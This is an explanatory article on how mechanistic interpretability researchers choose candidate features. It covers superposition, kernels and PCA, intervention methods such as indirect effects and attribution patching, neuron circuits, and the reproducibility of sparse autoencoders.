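# How to choose candidate features in mechanistic interpretability

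## What a candidate feature is and why choosing one is hard

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain what a trained neural network computes by examining the numbers it produces between input and output, and the weights that produce them. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say this work is needed because developers specify how a network learns but not what it learns. As a result, nobody has a list of what a network has come to represent. Anyone who wants one has to propose entries and check them, and there is no accepted theory of where the proposals should come from.

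### Activations, neurons and directions

A neural network turns its input, such as an image or text, into a list of numbers and passes that list through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the results, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights stay fixed after training. The numbers a layer outputs, called activations, vary with the input. A neuron is one position in a layer's list of activations.

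A layer with n neurons maps each input to a point in n-dimensional space. A researcher can compute one number from that point by choosing a weight for each neuron, multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results. The weights define a direction in the space. A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0.

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, are built from a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. Both parts add their output to a running vector called the residual stream. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), the model's prediction depends on what this stream has accumulated by the end.

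There is no reason to expect each coordinate of a residual stream vector to mean something. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why with a thought experiment on word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words, and puts the residual stream in the same class. If you apply a random invertible transformation to the vectors and build its inverse into the weights that follow, you get an identical model whose coordinates are totally different. Inside an MLP, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neuron axes special. Elhage and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis. This makes features more likely to line up with neurons, though often they don't. Many neurons are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several unrelated things.

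### More features than dimensions

One explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a layer uses overlapping directions to represent more features than it has dimensions. Only n directions can be mutually perpendicular in n dimensions, but many more can be nearly perpendicular. *Math for AI safety* (2026) states that, for any tolerance ε between 0 and 1, the number of directions whose pairwise overlaps stay within ε grows exponentially with n.

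Superposition causes interference between features. Take five features in a plane whose directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. When two neighbouring features are both present at strength 1, a reading along the first direction gives 1.31 instead of 1, because the second feature's direction partly overlaps the first. That error is tolerable, but if all five features were present at equal strength, their contributions would cancel exactly and the activations would be the same as if none were present. Superposition is useful only when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs.

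Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce this arrangement. They trained a very small network to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions and recover them, at different levels of sparsity. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. They said it was very unclear what generalises from such toy models to real networks.

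A neuron can also be polysemantic without superposition, so polysemanticity alone doesn't establish it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives an example in which two features lie along the two axes of a plane, one per neuron, and are then both rotated by 45 degrees. Both neurons now respond to both features, but the feature directions are still at right angles, and reversing the rotation fully recovers the original arrangement. Someone who inspects only the neurons cannot distinguish this case from real overlap.

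### A working definition

So a feature may sit in a neuron, or along some direction, or in something else altogether. Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, uses a definition that leaves this open. Take a property that a person can recognise and that an input either has or lacks, such as a certain grammatical construction. What the researcher wants is a function

F(activations or parameters, x) → a real number

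that detects the property in the input x with high sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of inputs with the property that the function flags. Specificity is the share of inputs without it that the function leaves alone. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 sentences contain a past-tense verb, and a candidate's value passes some threshold on 90 of those 100 and on 90 of the other 900. Both figures are then 90%, which sounds good, and still half of the flagged sentences are false alarms.

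The definition makes it possible to score a candidate feature, but it doesn't help researchers find one, and it doesn't imply that the network uses the number. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, illustrate this last point with refusal, a chat model's habit of declining harmful requests. If the activations in some layer predict whether the model will refuse, a researcher may conclude that refusal can be decoded from that layer, but not that the layer computes it. An earlier layer may encode some other concept that affects both the activations and the refusal. Proposing a candidate feature can therefore mean claiming that the network represents something, or making the stronger claim that the network uses it, which needs more evidence.

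### The size of the search

There are too many candidate functions to try them all. Lin's largest test case, Google's Gemma-3-270M, is small for a language model, with 18 blocks and a residual stream of 640 numbers. A person could look through 640 coordinates one at a time, but they have 2^640 subsets, a number with 193 digits. Any layer with more than one neuron also has infinitely many directions. Even if near-duplicates are treated as one direction, the number of clearly distinct directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons. These counts cover only weighted sums within one layer, and Lin's definition also admits nonlinear functions and functions of the weights.

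Besides taking a lot of computing time, a search over every direction can find detectors that work only on the inputs used to find them. Suppose a dataset has no more inputs than the layer has neurons, and the inputs' activation vectors are linearly independent. Then for any labelling of those inputs, even a random one, some direction reproduces it exactly. A complete search would therefore find a perfect detector for every property, and most of these detectors would fail on new inputs. Searching fewer candidates reduces the computation and makes a match better evidence that the direction tracks the property.

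### Rival meanings of "feature"

A definition of "feature" might narrow the candidates, but researchers haven't agreed on one. Elhage and colleagues considered three without firmly committing to any. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, but this treats "cat plus car" the same as "cat", which seems more basic. The second counts only properties that people understand, but a network that predicts how proteins fold may rely on chemical structure that no chemist has described yet. The third, which they leaned towards, defines a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They admitted that this definition is slightly circular, and it is hard to apply to the particular network a researcher is studying.

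Researchers have since continued to use "feature" in different ways. Joshi and colleagues list individual neurons, directions, entries in the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder (an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as sums of a few learned directions) and components of circuits among the things called features. They call any subspace a feature and treat what it means as an empirical question. Some of the confusion arises because the word has two senses. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out that "feature" sometimes refers to a vehicle, the thing inside the model such as a neuron or a direction, and sometimes to its content, the property of the input such as a curve or positive sentiment. Two people can therefore agree on a feature's content but disagree about which part of the model is its vehicle.

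Deep learning theory uses the word in another sense. There, a feature is something a network acquires during training, and it can be derived from the mathematics of training. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) studies two-layer networks that start from very small weights. Their loss, the measure of error that training reduces, stays nearly flat for long periods between sudden drops, and the network acquires a new feature at each drop. In linear networks the features are singular modes, in a simple kind of transformer they are principal components, and in networks trained to add numbers as on a clock face they are waves of particular frequencies. The paper criticizes mechanistic interpretability for lacking a framework that formally defines features and predicts when they emerge. The criticism is fair, though the paper's own framework covers two-layer networks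 and not language models. The two fields overlap on clock arithmetic, where interpretability researchers had already found such waves by taking small trained transformers apart.

### What a principled method would have to supply

Lin writes that the field lacks "a principled way to pick candidate features". She says this in an appendix to justify a speculative test of whether the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical object from deep learning theory, picks out features even far outside the conditions under which the theory holds. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) had already described the same gap in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They write that satisfying formal definitions of features are elusive, and that theories of why networks generalise, including the tangent-kernel theory, had either not yielded objects that interpretability could easily use or had not been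 successfully linked to it.

Judging by these complaints, a principled method would have to take a network and some data and return a short, ranked list of candidates without being given the answer. The ranking would have to be based on the network's computation, since otherwise it would be another guess. The method should also be able to return features that people have no name for.

A principled method for choosing features would also have to show how far its answer is unique. Joshi and colleagues, who discuss this as identifiability, argue that evidence usually narrows the explanations to a class without distinguishing between its members, and that an honest researcher states what that class is. They cite proofs that nobody can recover hidden factors from unlabelled data without additional structure. Researchers therefore have to assume something about sparsity, the data or how training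 works, and calling a method "principled" can only mean that they state the assumption and have grounds for it.

### Kernels, Gram matrices and eigenvectors

There is a way to get a ranked list without naming a property first, and it starts from similarities between inputs. A kernel is a function that takes two inputs and returns a similarity score. Over a dataset of N inputs the scores fill an N-by-N matrix. If the score is the inner product of the two activation vectors (multiply them entry by entry and add), this is the Gram matrix. Here it is for three inputs and a layer of two neurons:

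| Input | Activations | Score with A | Score with B | Score with C | Entry in top eigenvector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.71 |
| B | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.71 |
| C | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

An eigenvector of a matrix is a list of numbers that keeps its proportions when multiplied by the matrix, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix scales it. Multiplying (1, 1, 0) by this matrix gives (2, 2, 0), so (1, 1, 0) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 2. The last column of the table shows it scaled to length one. The second eigenvector, (0, 0, 1), has eigenvalue 1. The third, (1, −1, 0), has eigenvalue 0 because the layer does not distinguish A from B.

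The top eigenvector is nonzero on A and B and zero on C. It assigns a number to every input in the dataset, so it has what Lin calls "the right type" to be a candidate feature. To extend it to an input outside the dataset, she computes the kernel between the new input and each old one, multiplies each value by the old input's entry in the eigenvector, and adds the products. In the example, this sum is 1.41 times the first neuron's activation, so the eigenvector corresponds to a direction, in this case a single neuron.

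Any list of three numbers has the right type, even a random one. The top eigenvectors stand out because they account for the largest part of the similarity structure, but it is still a guess that the network uses the same patterns. The top eigenvectors also aren't always unique. If we add a fourth input D with activations (0, 1), the patterns "A and B" and "C and D" both have eigenvalue 2, and every mixture of the two is an equally good eigenvector. The matrix then determines the plane that the two patterns span, but not which axes to choose within it.

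Principal component analysis (PCA) expresses the same idea in another form. It finds the directions along which activations vary most and scores each input by its position along them. Barez and colleagues mention that Elman applied PCA in 1991 to the internal states of a small recurrent network, to follow them as it read a sentence word by word. If X is the matrix of activations, with one row per input, the Gram matrix is XXᵀ, while PCA works with XᵀX. The singular value decomposition X = USVᵀ gives the eigenvectors of both. The columns of V are the PCA directions, and the columns of U are the Gram eigenvectors. The PCA scores are the columns of U multiplied by the singular values in S, so they carry the same information as the Gram eigenvectors.

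The exception is that PCA normally centres the activations first by subtracting their average vector, while a plain Gram matrix uses the uncentred activations. Centring the three inputs above leaves only one pattern with a nonzero eigenvalue. That pattern is proportional to (1, 1, −2), so it still separates A and B from C.

Although the two views agree closely, kernels are useful because the similarity score doesn't have to come from activations. A researcher can use another comparison, such as one between the gradients of the output with respect to the weights (the tangent kernel, which Lin uses), and take eigenvectors in the same way.

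### The order of work

Sharkey and colleagues divide the reverse engineering of a network into three steps: break it into parts, form hypotheses about what the parts do, and test the hypotheses. To find features, a researcher therefore chooses a kind of unit, generates candidates of that kind, and tests them. The choice of unit limits which candidates can be found. PCA on one layer, for example, will never return a set of attention heads or a piece of a weight matrix. When a candidate fails its test, either the hypothesis about it or the choice of unit may be wrong, and the researcher has to revise one of them.

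## Deciding what kind of unit to look for

*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) surveys the kinds of unit a researcher can choose. It calls each unit a mediator, a term from research on causation for anything that carries part of a cause's influence to its effect. In a neural network, the cause is the input and the effect is the output.

The choice of unit depends on the researcher's goal, which may be to explain how a model produces a behaviour, to test an existing hypothesis, or only to find where in the model the behaviour arises so that it can be edited. Whatever the goal, a kind of unit is better if a few such units account for the behaviour (sparsity), on a wide range of inputs (generality), without picking up unrelated behaviours (selectivity), and if the account stays true to the original network (faithfulness). An explanation also has to make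 sense to people. These criteria conflict because coarse units tend to be general, while fine ones tend to be sparse and selective but harder to find.

### The options, from coarse to fine

For a sense of scale, Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, has 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads and an MLP with 14,336 neurons. In the table below, a native unit is one that the trained network already contains, so defining it requires no extra learned parameters.

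| Unit | Number in Llama 3.1 8B | Native? | Use that Mueller and colleagues recommend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full layer | 32 | Yes | Locating or editing a behaviour; narrowing a finer search |
| Attention head | 1,024 | Yes | Locating a behaviour; studying how a model combines information across a text |
| MLP neuron | 458,752 | Yes | Locating a behaviour; testing a hypothesis |
| Set of MLP neurons | 2^458,752 − 1 | Yes | Locating a behaviour |
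| Direction | Infinite | Usually not | Explaining a behaviour without a prior hypothesis |
| Multidimensional subspace | Infinite | Usually not | Testing a hypothesis |
| Non-linear unit | No fixed number | Varies | Further research |

A full layer contains all the information that later layers receive, which makes it hard to interpret. If a researcher replaces a layer's activations at every position in the text with those from a different input, the model produces the output for that other input, so the experiment doesn't show which part of the layer mattered. But a model has so few layers that even slow methods are practical, and researchers have used such methods to find and change facts that a model recalls.

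Each attention block contains several attention heads, which work in parallel. Some specialise in grammatical relations and others in linking a pronoun to the person it refers to. But a head outputs a whole vector, and almost every head has several functions. When a researcher disables one head, others may also take over its functions, so the experiment can understate its normal effect.

A neuron is easier to study because its activation is a single number. Mueller and colleagues cite a 2019 study that found neurons for tense, gender and number in a translation model and confirmed their roles by changing their activations. The main difficulty is that neurons can be polysemantic. If a neuron responds to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers, you can't tell from its activation alone which is present. A set of neurons can capture a concept that several neurons share, and researchers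 have found such sets for gender bias. But adding more polysemantic neurons to a set doesn't by itself separate the concepts they mix.

Directions can separate concepts that activate the same neuron, because a suitable weighting of the neurons can cancel the unwanted responses. But this weighting isn't part of the network, so a researcher normally has to learn it by optimisation. The result therefore depends on the training data and random starting values, and may not be faithful to the network.

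Some concepts need more than one direction. Language models represent the days of the week as seven points around a circle in a plane. Tuesday and Sunday have the same value along the axis through Monday, so distinguishing them takes a second coordinate. There are also features that no linear reading captures. Mueller and colleagues mention features that a network encodes in the length of a vector, whatever its direction. The vectors (3, 0) and (0, 3) both have length 3, but no weighted sum of the coordinates gives the length of every vector.

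### Measuring what one unit contributes

If there are finitely many units of a kind, a researcher can score each one and keep those with the highest scores. The usual score is the indirect effect. To compute it, choose a number m that describes the output, such as the probability of the correct answer. Run the network normally and record m. Then run it again on the same input, but replace the unit's natural value v with some other value v′ and let the later layers respond. The definition is

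indirect effect = m(unit at v) − m(unit at v′).

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.80 to "is", the correct next word after "The key". The researcher takes one neuron's activation from a run on "The keys" and inserts it into the run on "The key". The probability of "is" falls to 0.55, so the neuron's indirect effect is 0.80 − 0.55 = 0.25.

The result depends on where v′ comes from. A value from "The keys" isolates neurons that respond to singular versus plural, but misses others that the task needs. Setting the neuron to zero or to its average over many inputs removes all of its information instead. This finds more neurons, including irrelevant ones. For example, a neuron that detects the word "dog" may affect the choice between "is" and "are" after "The dog" even though it has nothing to do with grammar in general. Zero can also be an unusual value for a neuron, which gives later layers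 activations unlike any they normally process, so Mueller and colleagues consider the average more principled.

One input is not enough to rank units, even when the replacement rule is fixed. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* reports that exact scores vary strongly from one input to another. It also reports that this variation is amplified by methods for finding circuits, the groups of connected units behind a behaviour.

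### The cost of an exhaustive search

Scoring N units takes about N forward passes, or runs of the network, for each input. For the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B and 300 inputs, that is nearly 138 million passes. Scoring every pair of neurons would take about 105 billion passes per input, and scoring every larger set is infeasible. Researchers therefore often build a set from the neurons with the highest individual scores. This can fail when two neurons carry the same information and the network needs only one of them. Replacing either one alone then has no effect, so both score zero.

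Attribution patching is a much cheaper way to estimate the scores. It uses the gradient, which gives the slope of m with respect to each activation, and multiplies it by the proposed change in that activation:

estimated effect = (v − v′) × slope of m at v.

One backward pass, which computes gradients, gives the slopes for all neurons at once. Estimating every neuron's effect takes that pass and a forward pass on each of the two inputs, however many neurons there are.

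The estimate is exact only if m changes linearly between v and v′. In the example above, suppose the log-odds of "is" change linearly with the neuron's activation. The probability then follows an S-shaped curve, which is flatter at 0.80 than at lower probabilities, so the estimated effect is about 0.19 instead of 0.25. If the neuron's activation lies on a completely flat part of the curve, the estimate is zero even when the true effect is large. Mueller and colleagues add that these scores are technically not causal, because computing them doesn't involve replacing the value. A sensible compromise is to rank all the units by gradient and then measure the exact effects of those near the top.

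### Searching with labels

Researchers can't score every direction or subspace, so they use optimisation either to search for one that fits a description or to reduce the space to a finite list.

A simple way to search with labels is to use a probe, a small classifier trained on a network's activations. The researcher collects inputs, marks which ones have the property of interest, and records the activation vector h for each. A linear probe then learns a weight vector w and a constant b so that w·h + b is high for inputs with the property and low for the rest. The trained probe gives a direction, w, and a candidate feature, the number w·h. Early studies used probes to test whether syntactic categories or sentence length could be read from a layer. Barez and colleagues describe a later study, from 2019, that used the weights in w to pick out the individual neurons that had learned a concept.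 A simpler way to get a direction is to take the average activation vector of the inputs with the property and subtract the average for the inputs without it.

Probes produce many false positives because a direction w can correlate with a property without affecting the output. To check for this, researchers can measure the indirect effect by changing the activations only along w and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes.

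Distributed alignment search builds this check into the search itself. The researcher begins with a hypothesis about an intermediate step. Suppose a model adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it computes the sum of the first two before adding the third. The method then works as follows:

1. Take two inputs, such as 1 + 2 + 3 and 4 + 5 + 1. The hypothesised intermediate values are 3 and 9.
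2. Apply a learned, invertible linear transformation to the activations in one layer, which gives them new coordinates.
3. Copy a few of these coordinates from the second run into the first, and transform the activations back.
4. Adjust the transformation until the model answers 12, which is 9 + 3, instead of 6.

After training the transformation on many such pairs, the researcher counts how often the swap has the predicted effect. A high rate supports the hypothesis and identifies a subspace for the intermediate sum. Mueller and colleagues recommend this kind of method for testing hypotheses. However, it needs carefully matched inputs, and the learned transformation may introduce structure that the network doesn't use.

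### Searching without labels

Other methods need only the activations. They include principal component analysis, sparse autoencoders and clustering, which groups units that behave alike across a dataset. Each returns a finite list, so the researcher can measure the indirect effect of every entry. The researcher doesn't have to guess a concept in advance, but must work out afterwards what each entry responds to.

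Mueller and colleagues recommend starting with directions from a search of this kind when explaining a behaviour without a strong prior hypothesis. They cite evidence that sparse autoencoders account for a behaviour more faithfully with fewer units than neurons do. But in another comparison they cite, directions found with labels, including simple differences between averages, steered a model significantly better than sparse autoencoders did. So a method that explains a behaviour well may not be the best one for changing it.

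### New evidence for neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, challenge the view that circuits need many more units when built from neurons than when built from learned directions. They argue that earlier comparisons used the wrong values from the MLP. An MLP first computes a long list of activations, each of which passes through a nonlinear function, and then mixes them into a shorter output vector for the residual stream. Earlier studies treated the coordinates of this output as neurons. Only the longer list has a privileged basis, so features are more likely to line up with its coordinates.

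They tested both choices on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, using four sentence templates such as "The secretaries near the cars have". For each template they chose a circuit with 300 pairs of sentences and evaluated it on 40 others. The evaluation kept the circuit's activations and set all other units of that kind to their average. They then measured how strongly the model still preferred the correct verb form, using the difference between the two forms' logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. Faithfulness is the share of this preference that the circuit preserves:

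faithfulness = (circuit − baseline) / (full model − baseline),

where the baseline is the preference when all the units are set to their average. If the full model's preference is 5, the baseline is 1 and the circuit's preference is 4.8, faithfulness is 0.95. They also ran the reverse test, which removes only the circuit and should destroy the preference.

Circuits made from the longer list of activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made from the MLP outputs. They still needed somewhat more units than sparse autoencoder circuits when the researchers chose the units with integrated gradients, which averages the slope over several points between v′ and v. That method took ten backward passes. RelP closed the gap with one backward pass. It computes gradients as if each nonlinear step were multiplication by a constant, fixed at the value it had on that input. With RelP, about 200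 neurons were enough for near-perfect results on both tests, which the researchers ran on the original model. They count a neuron separately at each position in the text, so the number of distinct neurons may be smaller.

A circuit can be small without each of its neurons having a single meaning. A neuron could be essential for verb agreement in these templates and respond to something unrelated in other text, and neither test would detect this. A second experiment by Arora and colleagues bears more directly on meaning. In a task where the model must go from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, they found small sets of neurons that encode particular steps, such as city to state, and changed the model's answer by altering those neurons' activations.

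Other studies support this. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers have found small sets of neurons that implement rules of thumb for arithmetic, such as detecting which range a number falls in. They have also found evidence of sparse neuron computation in a larger language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Transcoders are auxiliary networks that imitate an MLP using features that are rarely active, and many of those features are "neurons in disguise", according to the subtitle of *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026).

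Neurons therefore seem a better starting point than the survey suggests, at least for locating a behaviour. They require no extra training and introduce no reconstruction error. Polysemanticity is still a problem for explaining what each neuron does.

### Units that combine a role with a filler

Mueller and colleagues think there are almost certainly undiscovered units that, for at least one of the three goals, offer a better trade-off between sparsity, generality, selectivity, faithfulness and, where it matters, human understandability. They suggest looking for multidimensional and non-linear features, and for regions that span several layers. For example, a region for syntax might consist of all the components with a large indirect effect on verb agreement. If disabling it hardly changed a model's ability to answer questions, that would suggest the model answers them from surface patterns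 without analysing the sentences.

*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes that networks combine each element, or filler, with a vector for its role in the structure. The proposed combination is a tensor product, which multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other and arranges the results in a matrix. The roles address a problem with representing a sentence as a sum of word vectors. A sum doesn't depend on order, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would get the same representation.

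Take cats = (1, 0) and dogs = (0, 1) as fillers, and subject = (1, 0) and object = (0, 1) as roles. Leaving out the verb, the two sentences become

cats⊗subject + dogs⊗object = [1 0; 0 1]

dogs⊗subject + cats⊗object = [0 1; 1 0]

where a semicolon separates the rows. The matrices differ, and multiplying either one by a role vector recovers the word in that role. For the first matrix, the subject vector gives (1, 0), which is "cats". The full proposal also applies a learned linear transformation that turns the matrix into an activation vector, so the structure needn't be visible in individual neurons.

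To test this, McCoy and colleagues train a model with exactly this form to reproduce a network's internal vectors. They then replace the original vectors with the model's and check whether the network still gives the same output. They report that the structure closely approximates the original vectors in small networks trained to manipulate lists and in seven large language models. Their most detailed study covers GPT-OSS-20b on arithmetic, logic, code and language.

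They also edited the representations. In "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they changed the role of "clever" from describing the subject to describing the object. The network then behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". This is evidence that the combined units affect behaviour, which a good approximation alone wouldn't show.

Each combination of a filler and a role still adds a fixed vector to the activations, so it is a direction in the ordinary sense. The proposal adds a rule that relates these directions. With 1,000 words and 10 roles, 1,010 vectors and one linear transformation can generate all 10,000 combinations. If the network stored every combination separately, knowing some of them wouldn't help predict the others. McCoy and colleagues fitted their model to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, and the model correctly predicted the representations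 of sentences in which "scientist" was the subject. This supports the rule, at least for tasks that people already describe in terms of symbols and positions. The researcher still has to propose the fillers and roles, so the method tests a suggested structure rather than discovering one unaided.

### Whether to start from a hypothesis

A hypothesis makes an infinite search manageable and gives a clear prediction to test. But if the test fails, the result usually doesn't show why. The network may not represent the concept, or it may represent a slightly different one.

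Mueller and colleagues illustrate this with a transformer trained on the board game Othello. Early researchers assumed that it represented each square as black, white or empty, regardless of whose turn it was. Later work found that it distinguishes the current player's pieces from the opponent's. A direction for "current player's piece" marks black pieces on one turn and white pieces on the next. Someone who labels squares by colour and looks for one direction across all turns will miss it, but can find it by relabelling the pieces as the current player's or the opponent's.

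An open-ended search doesn't depend on choosing the right labels, and it may return concepts nobody thought of. It can also return patterns the network doesn't use, list the same concept several times or leave out an important one. In the Othello network, such a search might have found the direction for the current player's pieces, but that direction's activations would have looked inconsistent to anyone still thinking in terms of black and white.

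## Taking candidates from activations, and how they can mislead

The best-known open-ended search uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The researcher picks one place in a network, such as the residual stream after a given layer, runs a large amount of text through the network, and records the activation vector there for each token (a word or part of a word). The SAE then learns to rewrite each vector as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary, which usually has far more entries than the layer has dimensions. Each entry, called a latent, has a numerical value for each input and can serve as a candidate feature.

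### How a sparse autoencoder produces candidates

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a list f of numbers, one for each latent, and the decoder turns the list back into an approximation of x:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The columns of W_dec are the dictionary's directions. The function σ sets negative numbers to zero, and in some designs it sets small positive ones to zero as well. Training adjusts both parts to reduce

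loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · S(f).

The first term is the reconstruction error. S(f) is a penalty for using many latents, and λ sets how much sparsity counts against accuracy.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents three features that never occur together, along the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. If the second feature has strength 2, the activations are (−1, 1.73). An encoder that uses the same three directions as its weights computes −1, 2 and −1, and σ turns these into 0, 2 and 0. The decoder multiplies (−0.5, 0.87) by 2 and recovers the activations. The SAE has separated three features in a layer of two neurons, which no choice of two axes could do.

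Early SAEs penalised the sum of the activations because the more natural penalty, the number of active latents, gives no useful gradient for training. Penalising the sum makes the activations too small. If one latent is active and its true strength is 2, training minimises (2 − a)² + λa, where a is the activation and λ is the penalty weight. This is smallest at a = 2 − λ/2, so if λ is 0.4, the activation is 1.8. Newer designs avoid this penalty. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest activations for each input and sets the rest to zero, BatchTopK applies the same limit on average over a batch of inputs, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent.

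To find out what a latent means, researchers look at the text on which it is most active. Alternatively, they have a language model describe it and check whether the description predicts where the latent is active in new text.

The result also depends on the researcher's choice of layer, dictionary size, sparsity level and training text, and on the random values from which training starts.

### What the method assumes

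SAE training assumes that networks represent features as directions (the linear representation hypothesis) and that only a few features are present at once. Each activation vector would then be roughly a sum of a few directions, each standing for one feature.

Using PCA to find candidates means assuming that the useful directions are perpendicular and that activations vary most along the most useful ones. In the example with three features, PCA could return at most two directions. If the features were equally common and equally strong, the activations would vary by the same amount in every direction, so PCA's choice of axes would be arbitrary. Without ties in variance, though, PCA gives the same answer every time, while SAE training can settle on many different solutions.

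If two networks had the same activations in a layer but used them differently afterwards, PCA would return the same directions for both, and so would an SAE trained from the same starting values.

### Incomplete dictionaries and composite latents

Some researchers hoped that a large enough SAE would find a network's true features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They mainly studied eight SAEs for the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, ranging in size from 768 to 98,304 latents.

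To test completeness, they added single latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the reconstruction error falls, the smaller SAE lacked the information in the added latent, and if it rises, the combined SAE now supplies the same information twice. Trying every combination would take too long, so they classified the latents by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted a latent in the larger GPT-2 SAE as new if its similarity to every direction in the smaller one was below 0.7. Adding these latents tended to reduce the error.

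In the dictionary of 1,536 latents, 657 had no close match in the dictionary of 768. One of them was active on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's error was 2.70 on inputs where this latent was inactive and 3.29 where it was active, while the larger SAE's error rose less, from 2.23 to 2.52. So the smaller dictionary had missed something, not just described it more coarsely. Errors kept falling as dictionaries grew, but slowly. The average error was 2.72 with 768 latents and 1.14 with 98,304.

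To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions in the dictionary of 49,152 latents. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 entries and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It split the latent for Albert Einstein into entries for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. It split the latent for rugby into entries for sports, Ireland and words that start with R. They then gave a language model the descriptions of the entries active for one latent and asked which of five latents they belonged to. The model chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

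The case against atomic latents is weaker than the case against complete dictionaries. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the parts leave out much of what distinguishes one latent from another. A network might also use a direction as a single unit even if it can be written as a sum. It could need one for Einstein, for example, to retrieve facts that aren't true of other German scientists. The experiment does show that the researcher's choice of dictionary size affects whether the list contains "Einstein" or its parts. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and keeping the one that suits the task.

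### A different dictionary from every run

Early evidence on uniqueness was encouraging. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) compared runs with two random seeds, which determine a run's starting values, and reported that SAE training was robust to the change.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, got a very different result with TopK SAEs. They trained two SAEs on the sixth MLP of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on the same eight billion tokens in the same order, so only the seed differed. Latents have no fixed order, so the researchers paired them one to one across the two SAEs, maximizing average similarity, once with the encoder directions and once with the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both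 pairings matched it to the same latent in the other SAE, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

The two SAEs shared only 42% of their latents. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in any one of them still had no counterpart in the other eight. SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Overlap fell as dictionaries grew and as more latents were active at once, and it rose with longer training. Paulo and Belrose suggest that earlier studies found more agreement because they used smaller dictionaries and the older penalty on the sum of activations.

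Some latents that appear in only one run are interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 at predicting where it was active. Shared latents had better descriptions on average, but a researcher who trains one SAE will miss some interpretable candidates that another run would have found.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, asked what goes wrong when a latent fails to reappear. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 and counted how often each latent had a match in the other runs, using only the decoder's directions. The average was about 75%. This isn't directly comparable with the 42% for Pythia, because the matching rule, the model and the dictionary size were all different. They also compared designs, each with 16,384 latents:

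| SAE design | Active latents per input | Variance explained | Latents with a match in at most 5% of runs | Latents with a match in at least 95% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU (older penalty) | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |

The most reproducible SAE design also reconstructs activations least accurately, so a researcher who compares SAEs by reconstruction error alone would tend to pick a less reproducible one. More training helped only up to a point, and about 8% of the latents in the main TopK setting were still unstable after ten billion tokens.

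Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing some stable latents from the reconstruction worsened the language model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable latents also tended to respond to surface details such as word fragments and punctuation.

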